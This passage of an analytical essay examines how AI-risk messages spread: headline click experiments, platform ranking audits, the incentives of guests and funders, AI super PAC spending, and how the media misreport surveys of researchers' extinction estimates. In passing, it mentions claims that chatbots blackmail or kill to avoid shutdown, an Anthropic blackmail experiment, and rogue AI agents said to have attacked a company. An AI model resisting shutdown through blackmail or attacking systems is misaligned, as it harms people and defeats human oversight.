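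Robertson and colleagues also predicted that words expressing fear, anger and sadness would each raise clicks. Sadness did, but fear lowered them, contrary to the common view that fear attracts clicks. A headline with one standard deviation more fear words (a standard deviation is a measure of how much headlines typically differ) had 0.7% lower odds of a click. The result for anger was inconclusive.

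That doesn't prove that fear hurts a video about superintelligence. A dictionary recognises only single words, so it can miss a frightening sentence with no obviously frightening word in it, such as "We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes!", which The Diary of a CEO used in two titles. Readers of Upworthy, which presented itself as a source of positive news, may also have wanted something different from people who choose a video about AI. But these experiments don't support the claim that fear in particular gets clicks.

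How a headline uses negative words may matter more than how many it has. In one of the trials, two headlines for the same story about children and cartoons each contained one negative word. The one saying the writer felt "crushed" by a child's choice had a click-through rate of 1.10%, while the one calling the child's answer "troubling" had 0.66%. Part of that gap may be chance, and the wording differed in other ways too. Still, Spartz's title also had a negative word before and after the change.

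Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, analysed pairs of headlines from the same archive and also found that negative emotion words increased clicks. Longer headlines and those with "I" did better too, while "we" and similar words lowered clicks. The "We" at the start of Bartlett's title could therefore lower clicks on YouTube, though the result may not apply there, because a sentence about "our" future uses the word differently from one about "us" at Upworthy.

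Matias (2024), who helped publish the archive both teams used, later reported that 22% of its tests may not have assigned headlines properly at random, probably because a server stored one version of a page and showed it to everybody for a while. Both teams repeated their analyses without the doubtful tests, and the results hardly changed.

The size of the archive matters because small effects are very hard to detect in a single test. By a standard rule of thumb, a test would need about two million impressions per headline to reliably detect a 2.3% rise from a rate of 1.39%. A typical Upworthy test in an early sample of the archive had about 16,700 participants in total. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger tests of a web-design claim, that rounded shapes raise click-through rates, found little or no effect. A video maker who says that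 a certain word "always works" is probably relying on far too few viewers.

### What ranking systems amplify

A headline experiment measures what people click on, but ranking systems determine what they see in the first place. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two sets of tweets for each of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. One set was the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking system had chosen for the user, and the other was the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users rated every tweet without knowing which set it came from.

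The tweets that Twitter chose expressed moderately more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more anxiety, by 0.23. Among political tweets, the gap in anger rose to 0.75. The comparison already accounted for whom people followed, so their choice of accounts can't fully explain the gap.

YouTube says its algorithm follows the audience, but these results only partly support that. Users said they wanted the tweets Twitter chose slightly more than the newest ones (0.06 standard deviations), but they wanted the political tweets it chose less (0.18). Yet Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranking switched on. People may keep reading an angry argument they would rather not have seen, and a system that predicts engagement will count their attention as approval.

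The audit covered only one month, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The platform's name and its owners' priorities have since changed. Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI funded the audit, but Milli and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which made it harder to select convenient results.

Audits of YouTube, by contrast, found that recommendations moved away from anger. In *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms*, Dagtas, Cakmak and Agarwal (2025) describe a program they wrote to browse YouTube without an account or viewing history. It started from videos about the territorial dispute in the South China Sea and followed the recommendations, which shifted towards neutral or joyful videos. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) describes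 a similar shift on Shorts, YouTube's service for short clips, starting from videos about the South China Sea and an election in Taiwan. The recommendations left those subjects almost at once, mostly for entertainment.

These audits are evidence against the idea that YouTube always leads people towards more alarming material. But when a program starts from videos about a tense dispute, almost any video that follows is likely to be calmer. Unlike the Twitter audit, these audits also had no unranked list for comparison. Results from a program with no viewing history are also little guide to what YouTube recommends to someone who has just watched three interviews about human extinction.

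### What applies to a two-hour podcast

A two-hour episode of The Diary of a CEO on YouTube needs a click just as a ten-minute video does, so the Upworthy experiments are a reasonable, if distant, guide to what makes people click on it. They don't show what keeps people watching, because Upworthy's tests counted clicks, while YouTube's title tests also depend on how long people stay.

Long interviews may help a patient host, because a viewer who leaves a two-hour interview after 20 minutes has still contributed twice as much watch time as one who finishes a ten-minute video. An interview with a guest who explains an argument well can therefore rank well without frightening anyone.

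Titles probably matter less in audio apps, because many episodes reach people who already follow the show and may put up with several dull titles if they like the host. A new viewer of a video has only the title and thumbnail to go on. Podcast sponsors may also pay for a place in the programme whatever that week's subject is, so an episode about AI doesn't have to be more frightening than one about sleep to cover its costs.

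The Twitter audit is a weaker guide to podcasts. In April 2023, Twitter predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replies and retweets, and an angry tweet can prompt both. A listener who is infuriated by something an hour into a podcast, perhaps while driving, can't respond as easily.

Podcast clips are more like tweets. The title of *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* states its main finding, and Robertson and colleagues suggest that fear and anger may matter more when people share something publicly than when they read it privately. Alarm may therefore do more to help a one-minute clip spread than to help the full interview spread. But the audits of Shorts suggest that YouTube's recommendations would soon shift from a grim clip to more cheerful videos.

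### Does alarm pay better than the alternatives?

Showing that platforms reward alarm would require comparing all alarming videos with all others, including those that few people watched. Articles about the success of alarming videos seldom mention the many that get only a few hundred views. ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, had little success on its own YouTube channel. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, all the channel's videos in 2025 and 2026 received just over 8,000 views in total, while a single video that ControlAI paid an established YouTube channel to make received 1.6 million. The group's message was presumably much the same in both places, so the difference probably came from the established channel's audience and skill.

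Alarming videos can also outnumber calm ones among the hits because people publish more of them. Suppose people publish 1,000 alarming videos about superintelligence and 100 calm ones, and 2% of each kind become hits. Someone who looks only at the hits will see 20 alarming videos and two calm ones, and may conclude that alarm makes a video more likely to succeed, although both kinds had the same success rate.

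Practical videos about AI also find an audience. Catherine Goetze, who gives tips on using AI as @askcatgpt, has built a following that AI safety groups wanted to reach. *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (Omeonga wa Kayembe, 2025), the only study here that looked at AI videos on YouTube, analysed the titles, descriptions and view counts of 157 videos. It found that practical and creative subjects were associated with more views, while speculation about the future drew a narrower audience. The sample is small and shows only a correlation. A large channel will get many views for almost any subject, and more people may be looking for help with a chatbot than are interested in the fate of humanity.

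Sceptics can use strong titles too. The title of Ed Zitron's episode, which calls AI a scam, is as dramatic as any that Bartlett's producers wrote for a guest who fears extinction. If such titles do well, audiences may be drawn to accusations and high stakes rather than to warnings about losing control of AI.

Video makers use the same style for politics. In *Paid actors, AI writing*, Tani (2026) reported for the news site Semafor on a video business that profits from America's political divisions. In one of its videos, a man called "William" sits at a kitchen table and reads a script about the mayor of New York, who "Panics", according to the title, as Taylor Swift sets off an exodus of celebrities. The video quickly got more than 474,000 views. Video makers who want to frighten people can choose many other subjects, and may drop AI as soon as another one does better.

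YouTube's surveys may restrain the worst titles, but outsiders can't inspect the system to check what the company says about the surveys. Viewers can also be satisfied with a video that misinforms them. Someone who believes a false prediction about superintelligence may rate the video highly because it seemed to warn him in time.

YouTube could help settle the matter by releasing the results of its title tests, as Upworthy did. Researchers could then select the videos about AI, have people rate how alarming each title is without seeing the results, and compare how well titles for the same video performed, including those that did poorly. Matias wrote in 2024 that European regulators were debating whether to require platforms to publish such tests, and that a Minnesota law due to take effect in 2025 would require technology companies to do so.

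## What do guests, funders and AI companies gain?

Advertising is only part of the reason people discuss superintelligence in public. Guests may also gain readers, donors, customers or political influence, and most risk something by appearing. Groups that fear AI pay video makers to cover the danger, while investors and AI companies have put more than $150 million into organisations that try to influence American AI policy.

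People who gain from making a claim may still be right. A locksmith who says your back door is easy to force wants to sell you a lock, but you can check by pushing the door. Motives matter more when listeners can't check a claim, as when a guest gives his P(doom) or describes what colleagues said inside a company.

### What guests gain and risk

Authors go on podcasts to sell books and to spread the arguments in them. Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with the writer Ezra Klein soon after it came out. He had been warning about AI for many years by then, so the royalties can't explain why he believes the book's argument. They might help explain the title, since a less certain one would probably sell fewer copies. The title is also a risk for him, because it makes it harder to change his mind quietly.

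Campaigners need listeners to sign, donate or protest. *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* reports that an interview with Roman Yampolskiy led many people to join PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who founded the non-profit Palisade Research, told video makers in Berkeley that he gets strangers talking by saying, "I think we might all die." But people may not listen again to a campaigner whose warning later looks exaggerated, and the campaigner's organisation will find it harder to raise money if the danger stops looking urgent.

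Academics have salaries, so they depend less on any one appearance. They mainly gain attention for their own research. Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio told Steven Bartlett about the kind of safe AI they are working on, and publicity can help Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, find donors and staff. Academics also risk losing the respect of colleagues who think they claim more than the evidence supports.

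Former employees can describe a company from the inside, which few other guests can do, and they get an audience for whatever they do next. Daniel Kokotajlo used his interview to promote his organisation's new scenario. He had earlier put his OpenAI shares at risk rather than promise not to criticise the company, which is better evidence of his sincerity than anything he could say on a podcast, but doesn't make his forecast more accurate. Former employees who still hold shares also benefit from the company's success and could lose money under strict regulation.

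An executive raising money has to convince investors that the technology will be enormously powerful, and everyone else that the company deserves trust. A long, friendly interview is a good place to do both, but it carries the risk that regulators will believe the executive's claims.

Sceptics also have things to sell. Ed Zitron has a podcast and a PR firm. The show notes for *Is the AI doom fever breaking?*, an episode of the computer scientist Cal Newport's podcast, link first to his latest book. Both men have audiences who came for scepticism and might leave if they softened their views, just as some of Liron Shapira's listeners might leave Doom Debates if he stopped expecting doom. Sceptics also risk being proved wrong, because they are on record about what AI can't do and AI keeps improving.

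### Who pays for the warnings

For about a decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on non-profits and grants to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, some safety groups are now trying to reach the general public by paying people who already have an audience.

ControlAI sponsored an episode of SciShow, a popular science channel run by the author Hank Green. The episode got 1.8 million views, slightly more than ControlAI's other paid collaboration and over 200 times the total for ControlAI's own channel. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects since it started a digital media accelerator in 2025, and it plans to spend $100,000 a month, according to its application form. The Frame Fellowship, which ran the Berkeley event, supports experienced video makers for eight weeks and requires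 at least 60% of what they publish in that time to be about AI's impact on society.

The fellowship's rule sets the subject but not the conclusion. A fellow could meet it entirely with videos about automation at work, and one fellow, Janet Oganah, mostly posts about jobs. In McCombs and Shaw's terms, the fellowship pays for a place on the agenda. It can still influence the conclusions without giving fellows a script, either by selecting video makers who are already worried or through the people the fellows meet.

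ControlAI's sponsorship decided the topic of one episode of SciShow, Hank Green's science channel, but it evidently did not convert him. He later told the newspaper that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He also pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with critics of AI hype, with Bernie Sanders and with a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

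### Who pays for the industry's side

Most traceable industry money goes through super PACs, American political committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million to support AI-friendly politicians of both parties (Fortune, 2025). It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its donors had provided $125 million by the time Scripps News published *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among the biggest donors.

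AI companies are on both sides of this fight. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. According to Scripps News, Anthropic provided half of the $80 million raised by the network's non-profit, Public First Action. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei personally gave the network $1 million, and that Anthropic barred the non-profit from spending the company's gift on elections. That condition may matter less than it appears to, because a gift that covers a group's other work can free the rest of its money for campaigns.

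The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law, and ran for Congress in the Democratic primary. Stan reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Bores and that Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Sledge's total from election filings is slightly lower, at $21.3 million. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is weak evidence of whether voters wanted less regulation.

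AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional races over the election cycle. In the closest races, most of the Republicans they supported lost, regardless of which network had funded them. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Leading the Future also has a non-profit offshoot, Build American AI, which promotes the industry's agenda between elections. In October 2025, Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that the offshoot would sponsor an advertising campaign for federal rather than state rules. By August 2026 it had about $50 million in cash and was starting a campaign for data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, first reported in Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

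Build American AI has also boasted of signing up more than 500,000 "grassroots" supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement* found that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on adverts to recruit them, or roughly a dollar each. The adverts used the race frame, asking people to help America's AI industry "beat China". The supporters are probably real people, but filling in an online form takes little conviction. Brad Carson called the list "vaporware", but he co-leads Public First Action, which is on the opposing side.

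Companies also pay influencers. Microsoft hires them to advertise its chatbot, Copilot, but neither Microsoft nor the influencers would tell Fortune (2025) how much it pays them. Paid promotion is harder to recognise when influencers share articles instead of advertising a product. *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, a November 2026 investigation by Model Republic, reports that over 80 influencers on X have "likely been paid" for more than a year to share articles that mostly favoured the industry. Some of the articles defended Nvidia's chip sales to China and others attacked "AI doomers". The campaigns apparently ran through Urban Legend, an influencer marketing company.

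*Paid influencers pushed Nvidia's China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (Radauskas, 2026) treats the payments as an allegation, which seems right. One post was labelled as an advert and named Build American AI, which is good evidence about that post, but the evidence about the others is weaker. The publisher, the Midas Project, is an AI safety watchdog and so has an interest in the story, but readers can check its work because it put the underlying data online.

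### Who has to tell the audience?

The sums above are public because super PACs have to name their donors, but non-profits like Build American AI and Public First Action don't have to. Even a super PAC's filings can be hard to follow. Leading the Future moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's investigation. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

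| Organisation | What it wants | Money | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Light regulation, one national rulebook | $125 million from donors | Names of donors to its super PACs |
| Build American AI | The same, through adverts and lobbying | About $50 million in cash in August 2026 | Its adverts; at least $500,000 came from Leading the Future |
| Public First Action | Stronger safeguards | $80 million raised | Anthropic, which has provided half |
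| Future of Life Institute's accelerator | More videos about AI safety | $100,000 a month planned | The budget, on its application form |

None of this helps someone watching a video. The Federal Trade Commission makes influencers disclose payment for commercial posts but exempts political ones. No federal rule requires disclosure for those, and only four states have their own rules, which cover state and local races (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026), an article first published by The New York Times). An influencer paid to recommend Copilot therefore has to say so, but one paid to mock "doomers" or to post about extinction may not have to if the post counts as political.

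TikTok bans all paid political posts, but the ban is easy to ignore. When NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, offered TikTok influencers money to support election candidates without disclosing it, 35% agreed (*Pay to Say*, 2026). Neither those offers nor the best figures on what influencers are paid concern AI. Tom Steyer's campaign for governor of California paid 17 influencers at least $5,000 each, and one with over 14 million followers received $400,000.

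The safety groups have been more open in at least one way, since ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute talk to reporters about their paid work. But it would be better to judge both sides by what appears on screen, because most viewers won't see an application form or a newspaper interview. A viewer who sees "paid for by ControlAI" or "paid for by Build American AI" can take the funding into account.

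### What does a dollar of attention buy?

Donors who pay for videos want to know which ones are worth the money. Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed a measure with Austin Chen of Manifund, a site that funds such projects. They start from the viewer-minute, one minute of video watched by one person, and adjust it for quality:

Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm

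Dividing by the cost gives a figure per dollar. Qa, the quality of the audience, is 1 for a random person and higher for someone with more influence. Abramovitch suggests that an audience of only the American president might deserve a billion. Qf, the fidelity of the message, measures how important the message is and how well it gets across, compared with an average video by Robert Miles, an early YouTuber on AI safety. Qm measures how closely the message matches what the donor wants to say, from 1 for a perfect match to −1 for a video that argues the exact opposite.

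One reader tried the calculation on *Writing Doom*, a 27-minute short film about superintelligence by Suzy Shepherd. It had 507,000 views, and the reader assumed that the average viewer watched a third of it:

507,000 × 27 × 1/3 = 4,563,000 viewer-minutes

That is about 228 viewer-minutes per dollar at a cost of $20,000, before any adjustment for quality. But $20,000 was the prize the film won, and the reader didn't know whether it covered the cost of making the film. If the film cost $10,000, the result doubles to 456. If viewers watched only 12% of it, which one creator gives as the average for his most-viewed podcasts, the result falls to 82.

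Abramovitch estimates that good AI safety channels produce 150 to 300 quality-adjusted viewer-minutes per dollar. By his calculation, a dollar buys about 8 unadjusted minutes through YouTube adverts, or 10 by paying people the world's average wage to watch. Channels that earn money from adverts and sponsors did best, because he subtracts that income from their costs. A donor who follows this measure will therefore favour videos that already do well commercially, and so whatever kinds of content platforms reward.

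The estimates also change greatly with their inputs. In the comments on *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, the same Effective Altruism Forum article, a creator wrote that Abramovitch was off by a factor of ten on his short clips and had counted $24,000 of costs instead of $8,000. The creator's own figures raised his score from 18 to 389. Abramovitch was willing to correct data but defended the costs because he counts unpaid time for everyone. The quality factors are even less rigorous. Abramovitch gave Miles's audience a 12 and the audience of Rational Animations, a larger channel, a 4, partly because everyone he asked about AI safety YouTubers mentioned Miles first.

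None of the three factors measures whether a video is true, so a misleading video with a clear message that the donor likes would score very well. Abramovitch acknowledged how subjective the message factor is and invited readers to put in their own values. An accelerationist could therefore use the same formula and get a negative number for every channel on the list. Chen disclosed his own interest, saying that Manifund might put more effort into videos.

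The main objection is that people can watch a video without believing it, or believe it without acting on it. Some may watch a whole video because it infuriates them. Michael Dickens, a commenter cited in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*, suspects that the hundredth minute affects a viewer much less than the first. The same article proposes multiplying views by the share that lead to an action. Its best example is a video by a small channel, Siliconversations, about how to email a politician in 17 seconds. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from about 80,000 views, or about 2.5%. ControlAI's video with Rational Animations had 1.4 million views but led to many fewer emails, a rate below 0.15%.

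Counting emails is an improvement for a donor who wants emails. But the count doesn't show whether the video persuaded anyone, because people who were already worried are the most likely to write. The article acknowledges that counting immediate actions would also miss a viewer who changes career years later.

### Do companies promote doom as marketing?

Critics who use the hype frame often say that AI companies warn of catastrophe in order to sell AI. Set out in steps, the argument is:

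1. AI companies say in public that their technology could cause a catastrophe.
2. Investors and customers take this as a sign that the technology is powerful.
3. The companies gain more from that impression than they lose by frightening people.
4. Executives give the warnings because of this gain.
5. So the warnings are no evidence that the danger is real.

The companies do give such warnings, although they disagree with one another. In May 2026, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) reported that Anthropic's co-founder Chris Olah had just repeated his company's warnings at a Vatican conference, while OpenAI was speaking more hopefully about work.

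A warning may also work as an advert. In June, Anthropic published "When AI Builds Itself", which suggested that AI was getting closer to designing its own successor. The company hoped this would bring "enormous good" and also warned of the dangers, but an investor could read the same report as an announcement of a very impressive product. Newport attacked the report in The New York Times. A West Coast Stat Views blog post about his article, *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026), credits him with the joke that Anthropic should win a Nobel Prize in marketing.

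The claim that fear is profitable for AI companies overall is much weaker. Fortune (2026) reported in February that AI had "a PR problem" and that technology companies were hiring expensive communications experts to fix it. In November, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Newport (2026) himself said in his May podcast episode that doomsday talk had looked bad for business. A defender of the marketing theory can reply that a company might raise billions from investors excited by the warnings, years before frightened voters block its data centres. That is possible, but we would need evidence about what investors responded to, and fast-growing sales would be an obvious alternative explanation.

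Newport is a critic of the warnings, but his account of their origin implies that the people who give them are sincere, which makes it a serious alternative to the claim about motive. *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* traces the warnings to rationalist groups that formed in the early 2000s. Some of their members argued that even a very unlikely catastrophe deserves a lot of effort if it would be bad enough, and spent years working out what a rogue AI might do. Newport writes that they had long asked what would happen *if* someone built superintelligence, but after ChatGPT they began to ask what would happen *when* someone did, and came to see themselves as humanity's potential saviours.

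Anthropic's history supports the view that AI companies' warnings about superintelligence are sincere. Its early investors included Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the biggest donors to AI safety, who are unlikely to have wanted the warnings as marketing. Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom were also writing about these dangers long before companies sold chatbots.

Newport's account of where the belief came from doesn't show that it is false, and neither would an executive's salary. A safety researcher who doubts that language models will lead to superintelligence made roughly this argument in a reply under Newport's essay. Human brains exist, he wrote, and they work by some algorithm that people may eventually discover and run faster on chips. Nobody knows whether that will take more than 20 years, and people routinely plan 20 years ahead for retirement or infrastructure.

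Newport has since used harsher language. In Amanpour and Company's *Doom Trolling* (2026), shown on American public television in June, he told AI leaders to stop "doom trolling". The two accounts are compatible, although this one sounds like an accusation of bad faith. Someone can sincerely hold a belief and also notice that repeating it gets attention.

Executives' behavior in 2026 partly tests whether their warnings were mainly marketing. If they were, executives should drop them when they start to hurt the company, and some did change their tone that spring. Axios' *AI evangelists chill out on worker-bloodbath rhetoric* (2026) noted that the softening came as OpenAI and Anthropic were expected to go public and consumers were turning against AI. Newport gave the same two reasons and added tougher questions from journalists. This is fair evidence that business pressure affects what executives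 say. But the softer statements were mostly about jobs, so they are weak evidence about extinction warnings, and Olah's Vatican speech shows that not everyone softened their tone. A sincere executive might also tone down a warning that was costing the company money.

Then in September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for AI development to slow down. Companies don't usually say such things shortly before a share sale, so this counts against the simplest version of the theory. A more careful version is still plausible, because a slowdown that applies to everyone would protect the companies already in front. Both companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that month, but they gave up little by doing so. A company gives better evidence that it believes its warnings if it holds back its own product while its rivals carry on.

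The political spending is also hard to reconcile with a single industry strategy. OpenAI's president helped to fund a network that attacks "doomers", and Anthropic funded the network that opposes it. If doom were good advertising for AI in general, the first network's backers would be spending large sums to undermine publicity that helps them. The marketing theory is more plausible if it is only about Anthropic, which may win customers by seeming more careful than its competitors. Even then, it would not justify dismissing the risk. Warnings from executives with a motive to exaggerate should count for less, but Hinton and Bengio have no chatbot to sell, and their arguments would still need an answer.

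### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency and has since started his own AI super PAC. He blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' negative feelings about AI, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. While the hype critics accuse companies of spreading fear to sell AI, Sacks accuses a well-funded movement of spreading it to hold AI back. Pro-industry super PACs add that regulation resulting from this fear would favour Anthropic.

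Parts of this are true. Safety donors pay for videos, some of the same donors invested in Anthropic, and Anthropic funds a political network that wants more regulation. Large companies can often afford compliance costs that would put a small competitor out of business, so the worry about Anthropic is reasonable. Anthropic answers that good governance requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself.

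The charge does much less to explain public anger. The Future of Life Institute's accelerator plans to spend about $1.2 million a year, while Build American AI alone had roughly 40 times that in the bank. Safety donors have spent far more over the years, but mostly on research and elite institutions that the average voter has never heard of. Much of the anger in 2026 was about data centres and jobs. The industry may also have caused some of the fear itself. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that monitors money in politics, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people dislike AI systems whose makers "say they will automate jobs and maybe kill us all".

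Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, went further than Sacks and blamed "doomers" for a firebomb thrown at Altman's home. A blog in the alleged attacker's name had discussed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The attack gives speakers good reason to be careful with their language and to condemn violence, but it is not evidence for or against their forecasts.

Kokotajlo rejects the idea that safety advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies, but he thinks many of them are "too cozy" with the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would really hurt them. His remark is more believable than most in this dispute because he was criticising his own side. Merve Hickok, who heads the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a non-profit that works on fairness and accountability, objects to the money on both sides. She said policymakers now treat AI safety as a camp to join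 or oppose, at a time when AI's effects on civil rights need more of their attention.

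## How accurately do popular accounts report experts and experiments?

Popular accounts of AI risk usually have a real source and get the central number or event right. Most of their errors are about who answered a survey, what counted as a catastrophe, by what date it would happen, or whether anything happened outside a test. Three widely repeated claims show this: that AI researchers see a 10% chance of human extinction, that chatbots will blackmail or kill to avoid being shut down, and that rogue AI agents attacked a company in July 2026.

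### What AI researchers told the surveys

The number for AI researchers comes mainly from a series of surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at six leading venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked 1,321 of these researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

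The mean is higher because a minority gave very high answers. Five researchers who answered 1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 64% would produce the same median and mean. Journalists can fairly report either that the typical researcher said 5% or that the average was 16%. But IFLScience called the 5% the "mean prediction", which made the average look less than a third of what it was.

The other participants got slightly different questions.

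| What the 2023 question asked about | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar disempowerment from future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, because humans can't control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcomes, such as extinction, if AI surpasses humans at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

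The median in the third row is twice the median for AI causing extinction in any way, even though losing control of AI is only one of those ways and so can't be more likely than all of them together. No individual was inconsistent, because different people answered the two questions. But the same gap had appeared in 2022, so the wording probably caused it. Grace and colleagues also cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on whether they had first seen examples of very unlikely events. AI researchers are presumably harder to sway, but the difference between 5% and 10% is still not precise.

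In March 2023, Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin wrote in The New York Times that a survey had reached over 700 AI researchers, and that half of them gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. The 2022 survey did have 738 participants, but the 10% median came from only 162 of them, who were asked about extinction or similar disempowerment from humans losing control of AI. Another 149 were asked about extinction or similar disempowerment from AI in general, and their median was 5%. The essay could have used the question about "extremely bad" outcomes, where 48% of a larger group gave at least 10%, so its claim was close to something the survey did find.

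According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey assigned versions of the extinction question at random, so the smaller group that answered each one still represents everyone who took part. This addresses critics who sometimes object that so few people answered each version. About 95% of people who started the 2023 survey finished it, so it is also unlikely that sceptics quit over the word "extinction".

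Only 15% of the researchers invited to the survey took part, which could skew the results if worried researchers were more likely to reply. Paul Christiano considered this possibility in a comment under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 researchers are worried, meaning they give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and that 30% of them reply, compared with 10% of the others. The respondents would then be 60 worried researchers and 80 others, so the survey would report that 43% are worried when the true share is 20%.

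AI Impacts has evidence against a bias that large. The invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and the researchers offered payment so that people without strong opinions would also answer. Only about a tenth of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought about the subject little or very little, the median was still 5%. In the journal version of the paper, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that most demographic groups responded at similar rates. This evidence shows that safety campaigners didn't produce the 5%, though people who find the whole subject silly may still have ignored the email.

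### The survey published in September 2026

AI Impacts published its next survey in September 2026, as several AI company employees were publicly warning of extinction. According to Portfolio's Hungarian report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the researchers wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. The median answer to the general extinction question had doubled from 5% to 10%, but the mean had risen only from 16.2% to 18.3%.

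The doubling makes the change in opinion look larger than it was. Across all three extinction questions, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%. If two or three in every hundred had answered 5% instead, the median would have been below 10%. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a small change of opinion can move the median from one common answer to the next.

Readers could also easily mistake the survey for a reaction to the news. The researchers collected the answers in December 2024, before Anthropic published its blackmail experiment and a year and a half before the break-in at Hugging Face. Portfolio gives the date and makes good use of it to argue that the worry was older than that month's headlines. The survey probably also underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew its list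 from.

A quarter of respondents put the probability of extinction at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* concludes that the field can't agree on anything. That is fair for the probability of extinction. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) notes that answers in the 2023 survey ranged from 0% to 100%. But 72% of the researchers in the newer survey wanted more work on AI safety, so they agreed more about what to do than about the probability.

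They were split on which pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing faster and 34% choosing slower. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. Opinion may well have shifted after the events of that summer, but these two results can't measure the shift, because the first question was about which pace would make researchers optimistic and the second was about whether to slow down.

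### One person's P(doom)

Most of the percentages people hear are estimates by individuals. On 8 September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote on X that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans above 10% "within the next decade". Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reported this carefully, noting that the estimate was his own and not Anthropic's, and that he later called the risk from today's models low.

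Other outlets changed the claim in small ways. The headline of McGreevy's Fox Business article, *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (2026), is accurate, but the page title shown in browsers begins "Senior Anthropic official admits", which makes an opinion the researcher volunteered sound like a company's confession. The summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) attributes the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and gives the timeframe as "this decade", which moves the deadline from 2036 to about 2030. The article itself has both details right, but many people read only the summary.

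NDTV dropped a qualification from Geoffrey Hinton's comments in a similar way. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes him telling the BBC that 10% within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", and also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it". NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that Hinton "says that there is a 10 per cent chance". It leaves out the second remark and presents someone else's number, which he had only called reasonable, as his own.

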